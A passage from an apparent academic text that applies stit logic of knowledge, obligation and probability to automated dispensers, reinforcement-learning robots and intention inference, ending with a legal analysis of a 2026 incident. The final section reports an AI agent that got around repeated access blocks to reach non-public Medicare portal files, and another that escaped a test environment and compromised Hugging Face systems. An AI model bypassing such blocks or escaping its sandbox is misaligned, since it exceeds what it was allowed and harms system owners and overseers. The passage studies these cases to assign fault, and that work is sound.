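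| The agent's probabilities | ⊙ᴮ¬g | depends on the share of allergic patients |

For purpose, one would also have to add Ramírez Abarca's family of intentions. None of the first five rows determines it.

### Logging the sensor instead

An engineer may object that the log recorded too little. If we add a column z for "the record showed an allergy", the reader's log differs from the blind machine's. The rule "never give A after an allergy reading" is then a trace formula, which holds if z → ¬g is true for every patient. A simple monitor can check it without a knowledge operator.

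For the reader this is correct. The rule it is meant to replace is "never knowingly cause a reaction", which forbids Kₐ[a]r. Make three assumptions: the controller's choice settles which drug the patient gets, A always causes a reaction in allergic patients, and the controller knows which drug it is giving. Then:

1. [a]r is equivalent to s ∧ g, by the first two assumptions.
2. Kₐ[a]r is therefore equivalent to Kₐs ∧ Kₐg.
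3. Kₐg is equivalent to g, by the third assumption and because knowledge is true.
4. So the knowledge rule forbids g ∧ Kₐs, while the engineer's rule forbids g ∧ z.

The two rules agree on every run if and only if z and Kₐs have the same truth value whenever the machine gives A. The reader meets this condition because its records are always correct and are its only source of information.

In principle, one can compile knowledge into a rule of this kind for any fixed system. In the models of Pacuit and colleagues, whether an agent knows something depends only on its local history, so a monitor can check for a list of the local histories at which Kₐs is true. If the system has n states and the agent forgets nothing, the monitor has to track the set of states the agent cannot yet rule out. There are up to 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, which is 1,023 for ten states and more than a million for twenty.

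But the list depends on which runs are possible, a set that Pacuit and colleagues call the *protocol*. For example, Uma's inference from Ann's message fails if the protocol includes runs in which Ann lies. A compiled rule is correct for one protocol, and its wording stays the same when the protocol changes.

**The sensor.** Suppose that clerks sometimes enter an allergy by mistake. There is now a run on which z is true and s is false, so the reader no longer knows that a flagged patient is allergic. Kₐs is false at every index, and the knowledge rule no longer forbids anything. The engineer's rule still forbids A for every flagged patient. If one entry in a million is wrong, the engineer's rule is clearly better, and the fault lies with the knowledge operator, as it did for Kim. A fairer comparison uses a rule that forbids A when Pₐ(s) is at least 50%. Suppose that 5% of patients are allergic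 and the records flag all of them. If the records also flag 1% of the others, a flagged patient has an 84% probability of being allergic, so the probability rule forbids A. If they flag 20% of the others, the probability is only 21%, so the rule doesn't forbid it. The engineer's rule forbids A for flagged patients in both cases.

**The environment.** If we move the blind machine to a ward that admits only patients who are allergic to A, moment m₂ is no longer possible. The machine's information set at m₁/h₁ shrinks to {m₁/h₁}, and Kₐ[a]r becomes true, although nothing inside the machine has changed. It has no sensor, so its log contains no allergy readings, and it satisfies the engineer's rule while knowingly causing reactions. It is odd to call this knowledge, since no part of the machine represents allergies. Under this operator, an agent knows everything that follows from what it observes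 and from the protocol, whether or not it could work it out. The modeller can avoid the result by keeping patients from other wards in the information set of a machine that cannot tell which ward it is in, but has to find out whether the machine can tell.

Suppose that drug A is amoxicillin and the record lists an allergy to penicillin. Amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin, so the allergy to A can be inferred, but a rule that checks for the word "amoxicillin" does not apply. If the patient is allergic to A on every run with a penicillin entry, then Kₐs is true and z is false. One can add "penicillin" to the rule, but every other kind of evidence that implies the allergy needs its own addition.

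The assumption that the controller knows which drug it is giving can also fail. Pacuit and colleagues remark that during a power cut you know you can flip a switch but not whether you can turn on the light. Similarly, if a technician may have loaded the drugs into the wrong slots, the controller knows that it can open slot 1 but not that it can give drug A. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen consider a similar variant of their bomb story, in which an agent disables one of two detonators without knowing which.

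The engineer's approach still works well for instructing a machine. Monitors for trace rules take little computation, and another trace rule, "never dispense before reading the record", covers a gap that the knowledge rule leaves. The blind machine breaks this rule with every patient but never breaks the knowledge rule. Trace rules are less suitable for grading a breach. Suppose B is out of stock and the reader has no way to refuse. It gives A after an allergy reading and breaks the engineer's rule, but ◇[a]¬r is false, so it could not have prevented the reaction. One can add a column for stock, but showing that the columns suffice requires the full model with its cells and information sets, and someone has to redo the proof whenever the records, the wards or the stock system change.

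### What the richer models cost

Logicians measure the computational complexity of a logic mainly by its *satisfiability problem*, which is to decide whether some model makes a given formula true. A designer faces this problem when checking whether a set of rules for the dispenser is consistent, or whether one rule already follows from the others.

Rong and Ding solve it for a language with □, individual stit operators, one stit operator for all agents together, individual obligations, X and U. Their models, called interpreted systems, are sets of histories with numbered stages. Two histories belong to the same moment at stage t if they are identical at all earlier stages. The usual conditions on choice apply, and the choice of all agents together is exactly the overlap of their individual choices.

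The completeness proof first builds models in which the group's choice may be finer than that overlap, then repairs them by giving each agent more options. With two agents and five possible outcomes, for example, each agent also names a number from 0 to 4, and the sum modulo 5 picks the outcome. Neither agent alone can rule out any outcome, but together they fix one. With three or more agents, an outcome wins if at most one agent votes for something else, and otherwise a default wins.

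This trick does not work for a single agent, because that agent would choose the outcome alone. The theorem as stated includes this case, but it is false there. A single agent has the same choices as the group of all agents, so [Agt]φ → [a]φ is valid, but it does not follow from the axioms. Adding it as an axiom repairs the system. Alternatively, one can model the dispenser's environment as a second agent, which the lottery machine requires anyway.

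Interpreted systems may also leave out runs that a full tree would contain. Suppose a controller may give B on any number of days but must give A eventually. Every finite stretch of B-days is possible, so a full tree contains the run on which the controller gives B for ever. An interpreted system can omit that run, which makes "A eventually" true. Rong and Ding point out that the two kinds of model have different logics, but they leave open which is better for reasoning about duties.

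Their proof also gives a decision procedure. Every satisfiable formula of length n has a model of size at most on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ, so satisfiability can be decided by searching all models up to that size. Ignoring constants, the bound is about 4 billion for n = 5 and a 309-digit number for n = 10. Rong and Ding call the bound very rough and expect that automata-based methods would reduce the time to doubly exponential.

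The table compares this result with others for stit logics that have no knowledge operator. "Complete" means the problem is among the hardest in its class.

| Language | Satisfiability problem |
|---|---|
| One agent, no time | NP-complete, like S5 |
| Two or more agents acting individually, no time | complete for nondeterministic exponential time |
| The same with X | complete for nondeterministic exponential time |
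| The same with X and U | complete for doubly exponential time |
| With X, U, obligations and the group of all agents | decidable in doubly exponential space |
| All groups, three or more agents, even without time | undecidable |

The first two rows come from *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007). Boudou and Lorini proved the result for X and U by building an automaton that accepts exactly the models of a given formula. CTL* without agents is already this hard, so adding individual agency does not raise the complexity class.

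*Properties of logics of individual and group agency* (Herzig and Schwarzentruber 2008) proves the result in the last row. The choices of three agents, say a dispenser, a cartridge and a nurse, locate each outcome in a three-dimensional grid with one coordinate per agent. The logic S5³ has an operator for each coordinate, which means "whatever value this coordinate takes while the other two stay fixed". For the nurse's coordinate, this is the same as "the dispenser and the cartridge together see to it". Any procedure that decided group stit would therefore also decide S5³, which was already known to be undecidable. The correspondence also shows that no finite set of axioms is complete for group stit. The problem doesn't arise with two agents, because the grid is then two-dimensional. Rong and Ding's logic avoids it because it has operators for individuals and for all agents together, but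 not for two agents out of three.

Satisfiability can be undecidable even for short formulas. *STIT is dangerously undecidable* (Schwarzentruber and Semmling, 2014) covers formulas with at most two layers of operators, about what groups do and what they can do. If the formulas may include denials that a group *can* ensure something, or denials that it *does* ensure something, but not both, satisfiability is NP-complete for any fixed number of agents. If they may include both, it is undecidable for more than three agents. Formulas of blame tend to combine the two, for instance that a team did not prevent a reaction and that no other team could have. With more than three agents, a designer who wants a guaranteed answer has to avoid such combinations or limit the formulas to individuals.

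Less is known about decidability once the language includes knowledge. Zhang and Li (2015), in *Decidability of Logics Based on an Indeterministic Metric Tense Logic*, proved two general decidability results that apply to logics combining knowledge, time and agency. Their language has operators for the next and previous moments, for individual agency and for a looser form of group agency. One still has to check whether their theorems cover a given condition on knowledge, such as the own-action condition. Boudou and Lorini left adding knowledge to their logic for future work, Rong and Ding's language has no knowledge operator, and the decidability of Ramírez Abarca's logic of responsibility is still open. None of these results covers the full language needed for the three dispensers, which combines "until", knowledge and obligation.

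Judging one particular dispenser only requires evaluating the formula in that dispenser's model, which needed four indices here, not solving the satisfiability problem. For alternating-time temporal logic, a related logic of what groups can achieve, Boudou and Lorini cite results that checking a formula in a given concurrent game structure takes polynomial time, while satisfiability is complete for exponential time. But checking is also complete for exponential time if the structure is described in a compact programming language instead of by listing its states. A dispenser with twenty on-off components has more than a million states.

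## A reinforcement learning agent with obligations: checking stit formulas on a decision process

Someone had to rank the drug dispensers' outcomes before anyone could determine what the dispensers ought to do. A reinforcement learning agent comes with a ranking, because its designers attach rewards to outcomes and it learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A group at Oregon State University uses these rewards to define the agent's obligations in stit logic, and a program can then check them.

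### From a decision process to a tree of histories

A *Markov decision process* consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for entering each state. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

A *policy* picks an action for every state. The agent's *utility* is the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives higher utility.

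Suppose a hospital robot carries medicines around a blind corner. If it drives slowly, it always delivers late and gets a reward of 8. If it drives fast, it delivers on time with probability 95%, for a reward of 10, and hits somebody with probability 5%, for a reward of −100. The run ends after any of these outcomes.

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, explain how to turn such a process into a stit model:

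1. The starting state becomes the first moment of the tree, every state that can come next becomes a next moment, and so on. A state that the agent visits twice becomes two moments, one for each visit.
2. Each action becomes a choice cell containing all the histories that begin with that action.
3. The propositions true in a state carry over to its moments, the transition probabilities carry over to the branches, and the value of a history comes from the rewards along it.

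The robot's tree has one moment of choice and three histories. Driving slowly is the cell {h₁}, where the delivery is late. Driving fast is the cell {h₂, h₃}, where the delivery is on time on h₂ and there is a collision on h₃. The model accounts for anyone the robot might hit through its probabilities, not as an agent. Actions in a decision process already have names, so Makarova and Abbas recommend using Horty and Pacuit's action types to translate decision processes into stit models.

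### What the best policy brings about

*Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2022) introduced the logic for these trees, Expected Act Utilitarianism. The logic uses utilities, hence the name, but does not commit anyone to utilitarian ethics. Its formulas can contain statements from probabilistic computation tree logic, which put bounds on probabilities. In these statements, G means "always" and F means "eventually". If c stands for "the robot hits somebody", then P≥0.99(G¬c) means that the probability that the robot never hits anybody is at least 99%.

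These bounds also help describe the case of Kim, the storekeeper whose guard might still come. If the guard makes his round on one night in fifty, Kim sees to it that frostbite is at least 95% likely, but she does not see to it that frostbite happens.

The obligation formula ⊗[a]φ is true if every action with the highest expected value guarantees φ. When calculating the value of an action, one assumes that the agent will make the best choices later. The best actions in the tree are exactly the translations of the best actions in the decision process, so a program can check an obligation without building the tree. It computes an optimal policy and lets the agent follow it, which leaves a *Markov chain*, a process with probabilities but no choices. The agent ought to bring about φ if φ is true in that chain. (If several policies are optimal, φ must be true in the chain of each.)

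For the robot, driving fast has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, and driving slowly has one of 8. The chain for driving slowly has no collisions, so ⊗[a]P≥0.99(G¬c) is true. That is, the robot ought to see to it that, with probability at least 0.99, it never hits anyone.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give an example in which an agent can take a gamble that yields 10 or 5 with equal probability, for an expected value of 7.5, or move on to a second choice between a certain 7 and a gamble with an expected value of 6.8. Moving on is therefore worth 7, so the first gamble is best. Both of that gamble's histories satisfy a proposition B, so the agent ought to see to it that B. If the agent moves on anyway, its best action is the certain 7, which does not bring about B, and the obligation no longer holds.

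The same example refutes a principle that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas list. They write "ought implies can" as ⊗[a]φ → [a]φ, which means that agents always do what they ought. But an agent that moves on does not see to it that B, although it ought to. The correct principle is ⊗[a]φ → ◇[a]φ.

The group began with Horty's ranking by dominance, under the name Dominance Act Utilitarianism. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer 2020) used it to analyse Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Intel's proposed driving rules for autonomous cars. Engineers usually write such rules in temporal logic, which describes how a car drives but not how it ought to drive. The deontic version made it possible to derive undesirable consequences of the rules. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) added algorithms that determine whether a system has a given obligation, and examined how obligations carry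 over to later moments. The 2022 logic replaced dominance with expected value because reinforcement learning agents act under known or estimated probabilities. These probabilities describe the environment, whereas the doxastic ought of Ramírez Abarca and Broersen uses the agent's own probabilities.

### When the reward is wrong

Suppose the designers penalise a collision by 20 instead of 100. Driving fast is now worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, which is more than 8, so the robot ought to drive fast. It also has the obligation ⊗[a]P≥0.05(Fc), which means it ought to see to it that the probability of hitting somebody is at least 5%. This obligation disappears only if the penalty is more than 30.

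Obligations derived from the reward therefore inherit its errors. An agent that maximises its reward meets all these obligations by definition, so in this logic only an agent that has learned badly can be at fault. The robot with the penalty of 20 does what it ought to do even if it drives fast and hits a nurse.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas accept this result because they want to find out which obligations a reward function creates. They argue that choosing a reward embeds ethical values without stating them, and that designers need to see those values. They say an agent "has" an obligation to bring something about if it seeks to do so by acting optimally. The robot's duty to risk collisions would then alert the designers to an error before anyone gets hurt. A system may have thousands of obligations, many of them trivial, such as an obligation to start in its starting state. They therefore built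 a search procedure that learns from a designer's feedback which obligations interest her, and tried it in a small pilot study. Their argument is a good defence of the method as a test of rewards. But ⊗ then describes an agent's goals, and a court needs a standard that those goals can violate.

Makarova and Abbas supply such a standard by keeping the agent's mission separate from its norms. Their example is a home care robot that earns more reward the sooner it has reminded a person to take her medication, helped her shower and made breakfast. People also expect breakfast to follow the shower on most days, and medication to follow breakfast except on fasting days. A single reward that balances all this is hard to write, so they keep the mission in the reward and express the norm as a formula that the policy has to satisfy.

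Makarova and Abbas concede that this solution, which leaves out a hidden reward for the norm, "goes against the basic premise of oughts in stit logics". Obligations in stit theory come from values, so the norm must have a hidden reward of its own, and the agent must maximise the mission reward among the policies that maximise the hidden one. Makarova and Abbas suspect that for many norms no reward attached to single states would work. Values attached to whole histories might work, but somebody would first have to say which histories are good, and that again requires a formula.

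Suppose the robot also has a medium speed with a collision probability of 0.5%, and the norm permits up to 1%, so slow and medium are allowed and fast is not. If the hidden reward is u for a delivery at any speed and v for a collision, an action with collision probability p is worth u − p(u − v). Slow and medium are then equally good only if u = v, which makes fast equally good too. No such reward makes exactly the permitted actions optimal, because expected value is linear in p, while the norm treats all probabilities up to 1% alike.

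Makarova and Abbas wonder whether the models with two values per history, which Ramírez Abarca and Broersen used only to complete a proof, could represent the two rewards. This would still require a source for the second value.

### Improving a policy under a norm

The algorithm of Makarova and Abbas handles norms of the form "with probability at least λ, condition Φ holds until Ψ does", which includes reaching a target. It works as follows:

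1. Start with a policy that satisfies the norm, which one can find by maximising the probability of meeting the condition.
2. In a given state, compute the probability of meeting the condition under the current policy from each possible next state.
3. For each available action, use these figures to compute the probability of meeting the condition if the agent takes that action now and follows the current policy afterwards. Discard the actions for which it is below λ. If the condition can no longer be met from this state, keep all actions.
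4. Find the remaining action with the highest mission utility, and switch to it if that raises the utility.
5. Go through the states in this way until a full pass changes nothing.

An exploratory version of the algorithm picks a remaining action at random with probability ε and switches to it even if utility falls. Makarova and Abbas state a theorem that, for ε = 0, the algorithm stops at a policy that satisfies the norm and that no permitted change in a single state can improve. A better policy may still exist if reaching it requires several changes at once. For ε > 0, the algorithm will eventually visit the best policy, but they admit that this guarantee amounts to little more than brute force.

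The theorem is false as it stands, because step 3 tests the effect of taking the new action once, whereas step 4 switches to it permanently. Suppose a robot must reach its charger with probability at least 90%. It earns 1 for every minute on the ward and nothing at the charger, and each minute's reward counts for 0.9 times the one before. Its current policy is to go to the charger, which is worth 1. Staying for a minute and then going also reaches the charger for certain, so staying passes the test. Its value is higher, at 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, so the algorithm switches to staying. The robot then stays on the ward for ever and violates the norm. A simple repair is for the algorithm to recompute the probability for the whole changed policy from the starting state before accepting a change. With that check, every accepted policy satisfies the norm, each change raises utility, and there are finitely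 many policies, so the rest of the proof works.

Makarova and Abbas tested the algorithm on two small processes from earlier papers and found the best permitted policy for each by exhaustive search. The first process has four states, s₀ to s₃. The second is a robot on a grid with six states, one of them a hazard, where obstacles make its movements uncertain. The table gives the results for ε = 0.

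| Process | Norm | Best permitted utility | Result of the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | reach s₃ with probability at least 40% | 71.05 | 71.05 |
| Four states | reach s₂ without passing s₃, at least 56% | 69.98 | 69.98 |
| Six states | reach s₂, at least 30% | 78.71 | 26.03 |
| Six states | reach a goal without passing the hazard, at least 85% | 168.42 | stopped at a worse policy |

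In the third test, the starting policy differed from a best one only in state s₄. But the algorithm visited s₁ first, made a change there that raised utility from 14.64 to 26.03, and never made the one needed in s₄. The last two rows show how much a norm can reduce utility. The grid robot can earn at least 168.42, but requiring a 30% chance of reaching s₂ cuts this to 78.71.

Over 100 runs for each value of the exploration rate ε, the algorithm did best on norms about reaching a target when ε was between 0.1 and 0.4. It got stuck at smaller values and failed to settle at larger ones. On the norm about the hazard, it succeeded most often at ε = 0.4, finding the best policy in 42 of the 100 runs. In the timing test, each run took less than 0.16 seconds on a laptop.

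These examples are tiny. Five actions in each of six states give at most 15,625 policies, but four actions in each of twenty states give about a trillion, too many to check the result by brute force. The algorithm also needs the transition probabilities and rewards as input, so the agent learns nothing from experience in these tests. The algorithm covers one agent with one norm and does not address conflicts between norms.

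### A reckless robot and an unlucky one

An agent subject to a norm can be at fault, but the grade of fault depends on what the agent knew. The logic has no knowledge operator, and a policy in a Markov decision process is a function of the actual state, as if the agent could observe all of it.

In the example of the robot at the corner, with a collision penalty of 100, somebody is behind the corner on 10% of trips. Driving fast on those trips causes a collision half the time, which gives the 5% above. Two robots each have a camera pointed at a mirror. The camera signals movement on 90% of trips when somebody is there and on 10% of trips when nobody is. On one trip each, the robots drive fast and hit somebody behind the corner. The first robot's camera had signalled movement, and the second robot's had not.

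The two robots get the same verdict under either definition of the state. If the state records whether somebody is behind the corner, both drove fast in a state where that was worth −45 and driving slowly was worth 8. If it does not, both took a 5% risk of a collision when they ought to have driven slowly.

A *partially observable* Markov decision process adds a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state, and the agent chooses its actions based on what it has observed. Makarova and Abbas leave this extension to future work, but the information sets are easy to define from local histories, as they were for the dispensers. Here a local history contains the agent's observations and its actions, up to and including the present one. The resulting sets satisfy the own-action condition, and they satisfy the uniformity condition if situations that look the same to the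 agent offer actions with the same names.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that somebody is behind the corner is 50% after a signal and 1.2% without one. The risk from driving fast is half of that in each case, or 25% and 0.6%.

| Robot | Camera | Risk of a collision | Value of fast | Value of slow | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | movement | 25% | −17.5 | 8 | slow |
| Second | nothing | 0.6% | 9.3 | 8 | fast |

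Let g stand for "the robot drives fast". The formula for recklessness from the anaesthetist's case needs one change, since driving fast does not guarantee a collision:

Fc ∧ Pₐ(Fc) ≥ t ∧ ⊙ᴮ¬g.

With a threshold t of 5%, the first robot is reckless and the second is unlucky. Neither knows that somebody is there, because a signal can be false and a missing signal doesn't show whether anybody is there.

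With full observation, one can find an optimal policy in time polynomial in the number of states, but with partial observation the problem is PSPACE-hard even for a limited number of steps. If the number of steps is also unlimited, no algorithm can decide in general whether some policy reaches a target with probability at least λ, so the algorithm for norms is not guaranteed to complete even its first step. The number of information sets also grows exponentially with the length of the record. Judging one robot after an accident takes much less computation, because one only has to update the probabilities along that robot's actual record.

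An ideal reasoner would assign these probabilities given the robot's observations, but a trained network may never compute anything like them, so they are closer to the probabilities of the reasonable agent ρ than to the robot's own beliefs. This makes them better for judging negligence than recklessness, unless there is evidence that the network represents the risk.

### Reading intention off a policy

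Another line of work avoids the question of belief and infers intention from behaviour. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, compare an agent's policy with the policies that would make a harmful event most and least likely. Let P_max and P_min be the probabilities of the event under those two policies and P_π its probability under the agent's own. They define two numbers for each state:

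- The *scope of agency* is P_max − P_min, which measures how much the agent can influence the event.
- The *intention quotient* is (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min). It is 1 if the agent does as much as possible to bring the event about and 0 if it does as much as possible to avoid it.

For a sequence of states, the method averages the scope of agency and the quotients, giving more weight to quotients in states where the agent had more influence. If the average scope is too small or the average quotient falls between two thresholds, the method examines similar scenarios until it has enough evidence or reaches a limit.

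Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), develops the method and applies it to a simulated collision in which a car hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk. A parked truck blocked the view and a puddle made the road slippery. The model has about 120,000 states. If the scope of agency is at least 0.5, a quotient of 0.75 or more counts as evidence of intention and a quotient of 0.25 or less counts as evidence against it.

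The first driver is a program that heads for the end of the street and hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance. In the original scenario its quotient was 0.73, but its scope of agency was only 0.18, since it could do little on the wet road. Cano Córdoba then varied the puddle, the pedestrian's caution and whether the truck was there. Across 21 scenarios, including the original, the quotient was 0.84 and the scope 0.50, enough to conclude that there was evidence of intention. The comparison with two other drivers gave these results:

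| Driver | Scenarios | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it can | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | intentional |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | undecided |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | not intentional |

Cano Córdoba suggests that recklessness and negligence produce quotients in the middle of the range. This works at the crosswalk because a driver who wants to hit the pedestrian can wait until the pedestrian is vulnerable, which a driver who ignores him will not do. It fails at the robot's corner because driving fast is the most dangerous action available when somebody is there. A robot that always drives fast therefore has a quotient of 1 and a scope of agency of 0.5, and it counts as intentional although it is merely indifferent. The second camera robot also gets a quotient of 1 for its unlucky trip. Comparing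 that trip with others on which the camera signals movement lowers the quotient, because the robot slows down when it gets that signal. Such scenarios can partly replace an information set, but only if the analyst thinks of varying what the agent could see.

The method also ignores the reward, which is the best evidence that the indifferent robot does not aim at collisions. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, consider a definition of intention from the legal philosopher Antony Duff: the agent wants an outcome, believes that an action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. If the reward represents what the robot wants, then the robot would not intend collisions by this definition, however high its quotient, because they reduce its reward.

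The belief is harder to find, because many learning agents are *model-free*, which means they have no model of what their actions lead to and look up an action for each situation. Ashton and Franklin argue that such agents can still have intentions, just as people act intentionally out of habit without deliberating. They acknowledge the opposing argument that criminal law excuses what people do while sleepwalking, and that if looking up an action is like sleepwalking, model-free agents never act intentionally. They still think the law cannot do without intention, because offences such as fraud require an intent to deceive, and judging machines only by negligence would leave such laws unenforceable.

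Cano Córdoba concedes that without the agent's beliefs one can find only evidence of intention. In one of his examples, a car's camera misreads 30 km/h speed limit signs as 80, so the car speeds up to 80 in 30 zones. Its quotient towards speeding is high, although it is trying to keep to the limit. He replies that for other road users such a systematic fault is equivalent to intentional speeding. That is a reasonable standard for deciding whether the car should be on the road, but the law's grades of fault must also distinguish mistake from purpose. Observation histories would make this possible, because they would show that the camera read 80. If such readings are usually right, the car probably believes it is within the limit, and the question becomes whether the people who tested the camera were at fault.

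## The 2026 Medicare portal breach: whose knowledge counts when an AI agent does harm

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI gained unauthorised access to a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. To judge whether this conduct was knowing, reckless or negligent, we need the information sets of the agent, the people who gave it its task and the people who built it. Most of the facts that would determine those sets are not public.

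### The public record

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September. According to the transcript of his *Press conference* (2026), OpenAI's research team had used an internal model to research public spending on medicines. The agent met "repeated blocks", found a way around them and reached public and non-public files. The portal holds non-sensitive statistics, and the government had no evidence that the agent had reached anybody's personal information. Albanese sought urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence.

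Two months later a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, from which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) compiled a timeline. The agent lacked the safeguards usual in OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal early on 19 June, Australian time. By 12 August OpenAI's security team had documented the incident, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.

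OpenAI acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) put the number of agencies at four in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*.

It is less clear whether the incident was a hack in the ordinary sense. Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that security researchers questioned that description, and that neither side had released the agent's activity logs by 25 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the government later published 18 recommendations from a review of the incident but withheld the findings.

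### Three parties and their formulas

OpenAI both developed and deployed the agent, but different people may have filled the two roles. Let *a* be the agent, *r* the research team that deployed it and *e* the engineers who developed it. Let n stand for "these files are off limits to the agent", g for "the agent opens them", and u for g and n together. The research team starts the run (s), and the engineers supply the agent without the usual safeguards (w).

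| Party | Knowing | Reckless | Negligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | u ∧ Pₐ(n) ≥ 0.95 | u ∧ Pₐ(n) ≥ t ∧ ⊙ᴮ¬g | u ∧ Pₐ(n) < t ∧ Pᵨ(n) ≥ t |
| Research team | u ∧ Pᵣ(u) ≥ 0.95 | u ∧ Pᵣ(u) ≥ t ∧ ⊙ᴮ¬s | u ∧ Pᵣ(u) < t ∧ Pᵨ(u) ≥ t |
| Engineers | u ∧ Pₑ(u) ≥ 0.95 | u ∧ Pₑ(u) ≥ t ∧ ⊙ᴮ¬w | u, after omitting a check that they ought to have made by ρ's probabilities |

As before, t is the threshold for a substantial risk, ⊙ᴮ is the doxastic ought of the party in that row, and ρ is a reasonable agent with the same evidence as that party. The formulas use "practically certain" in place of the knowledge operator, as they did for Kim. The omitted-check formula applies to the engineers because they partly control how much evidence they have, as did the hospital that switched off its monitors.

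The agent's row has n where the others have u. An agent that is sure the files are off limits is just as aware of this even if its attempt to open one may fail, as it did at the Institute.

| Party | Fact that would decide the grade | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | What the refusals looked like to it | No |
| Research team | What it knew about how such agents behave when blocked | No |
| Engineers | How often earlier runs had got around blocks, and who had read the records | Only in part |

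### What the refusals told the agent

Albanese described the blocks as telling the agent "no". If the agent received messages saying it had no permission, its information set contained few indices at which it was allowed to access the files. But if it received only error messages, a fault in the website would have explained them nearly as well as a lack of permission.

The number of refusals matters too, but only if they are independent. Suppose there is a 30% probability that the files are off limits before the agent tries anything, and that each attempt is refused 90% of the time if they are off limits and 30% if they are not. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they are off limits is 56% after one refusal, 79% after two, 92% after three and 97% after four. The agent's conduct counts as knowing after four refusals, but at most as reckless after one. If a single fault in the website would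 produce the same error every time, though, the probability stays at 56% however many refusals follow. The phrase "repeated blocks" could describe either case, so we need the logs to tell them apart.

Recklessness also requires that the agent ought to have stopped, which depends on how we rank the outcomes. If we rank them by the rewards the model received in training, bypassing the block could become its duty, just as too small a penalty gave the hospital robot a duty to drive fast. The ranking has to come from outside the training, for instance from the law on access to computers.

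The failed attempt at the Institute is relevant to what the agent was trying to do. If it was seeking non-public data as such, it had the same aim at both sites. If it was seeking spending figures from any source, it bypassed the blocks only as a means of getting them. OpenAI could test which it was by running the same model on the same task with the figures freely available and counting how often it still tries to get the restricted files.

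### A tiny risk, a billion times

The research team asked for ordinary research. Starting the run did not guarantee a breach, so [r]u is false, and nothing public suggests that the team thought a breach at all likely. Martin quotes OpenAI's statement that its models "took actions we did not intend". On these facts, the team was neither knowing nor reckless about this run.

The verdict can change if we judge the whole programme instead of one run. Suppose the chance of a breach is one in a hundred million per run, and a company starts a billion runs. It should expect ten breaches, and the probability of at least one is above 99.99%. No single decision to start a run meets the threshold for recklessness, but the decision to carry out the programme meets the threshold for knowledge. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, though the public accounts do not give the share with internet access.

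Lawyers know this problem from factories and building sites, where a manager may be sure that somebody will eventually get hurt. In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the legal scholar Kenneth Simons argued that such knowledge is usually less culpable than knowledge that a particular act will harm a particular person. The formulas do not contain this distinction. Their result depends on whether the modeller treats "start this run" or "carry out this programme" as the choice cell, and both are legitimate. The programme is probably the better unit for judging a company, because somebody decides at that level whether to add safeguards and read logs.

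### What the engineers could have foreseen

Some evidence about AI agents was public before the breach. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already put its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* online. It includes 24 incidents from public documents, three of them from an OpenAI blog post, and METR believes that most happened in real use. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, separately reported that OpenAI's models had edited a wiki. OpenAI took this to be another instance of misalignment that it had already documented in its internal coding agents.

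On 21 July, according to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, OpenAI reported that an agent had broken out of a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for machine learning models. This report came too late to show that the company should have expected the Medicare breach, because the engineers' information set in June reflects only what they could tell apart then. The Hugging Face incident bears on what they should have done from late July onwards.

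The verdict on negligence also depends on how we describe the risk. "An agent will misbehave somehow" is more probable than "an agent will get around an access restriction", which is more probable than "an agent will enter the Medicare portal". With a fixed probability threshold for negligence, the engineers can be negligent under the broad description and blameless under the narrow one. English and Scottish law uses a middle level of description. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy suffered burns when a paraffin lamp fell into an open manhole and exploded. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but burns from the lamp were foreseeable, and that was enough for liability. By analogy, the engineers needed to foresee only that the agent might enter systems it had no right to enter. The evidence of how likely this seemed to them is in OpenAI's internal records, of which the public has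 seen very little.

The relevant knowledge may also have been spread across several people. Suppose the engineers knew that such agents get around blocks but not what tasks the agents would receive, while the research team knew that its task would lead to restricted files but not how the agents behaved. Neither group would have expected a breach. A group has *distributed* knowledge of φ if φ holds at every index that lies in the information sets of all its members. The two groups together would have had distributed knowledge of the danger.

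Courts and legislators disagree about whether such knowledge belongs to the company. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an American appeals court held that a company knows the sum of what its employees know. Australia's federal Criminal Code lets a court add up the conduct of many employees to find a company negligent, but a finding of knowledge or recklessness requires that the company authorised or permitted the offence, for example through its managers or its corporate culture. So if nobody at OpenAI put the two facts together, the company might have acted knowingly under the American rule but at most negligently under the Australian one.

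### Foreseeable misuse under the EU AI Act

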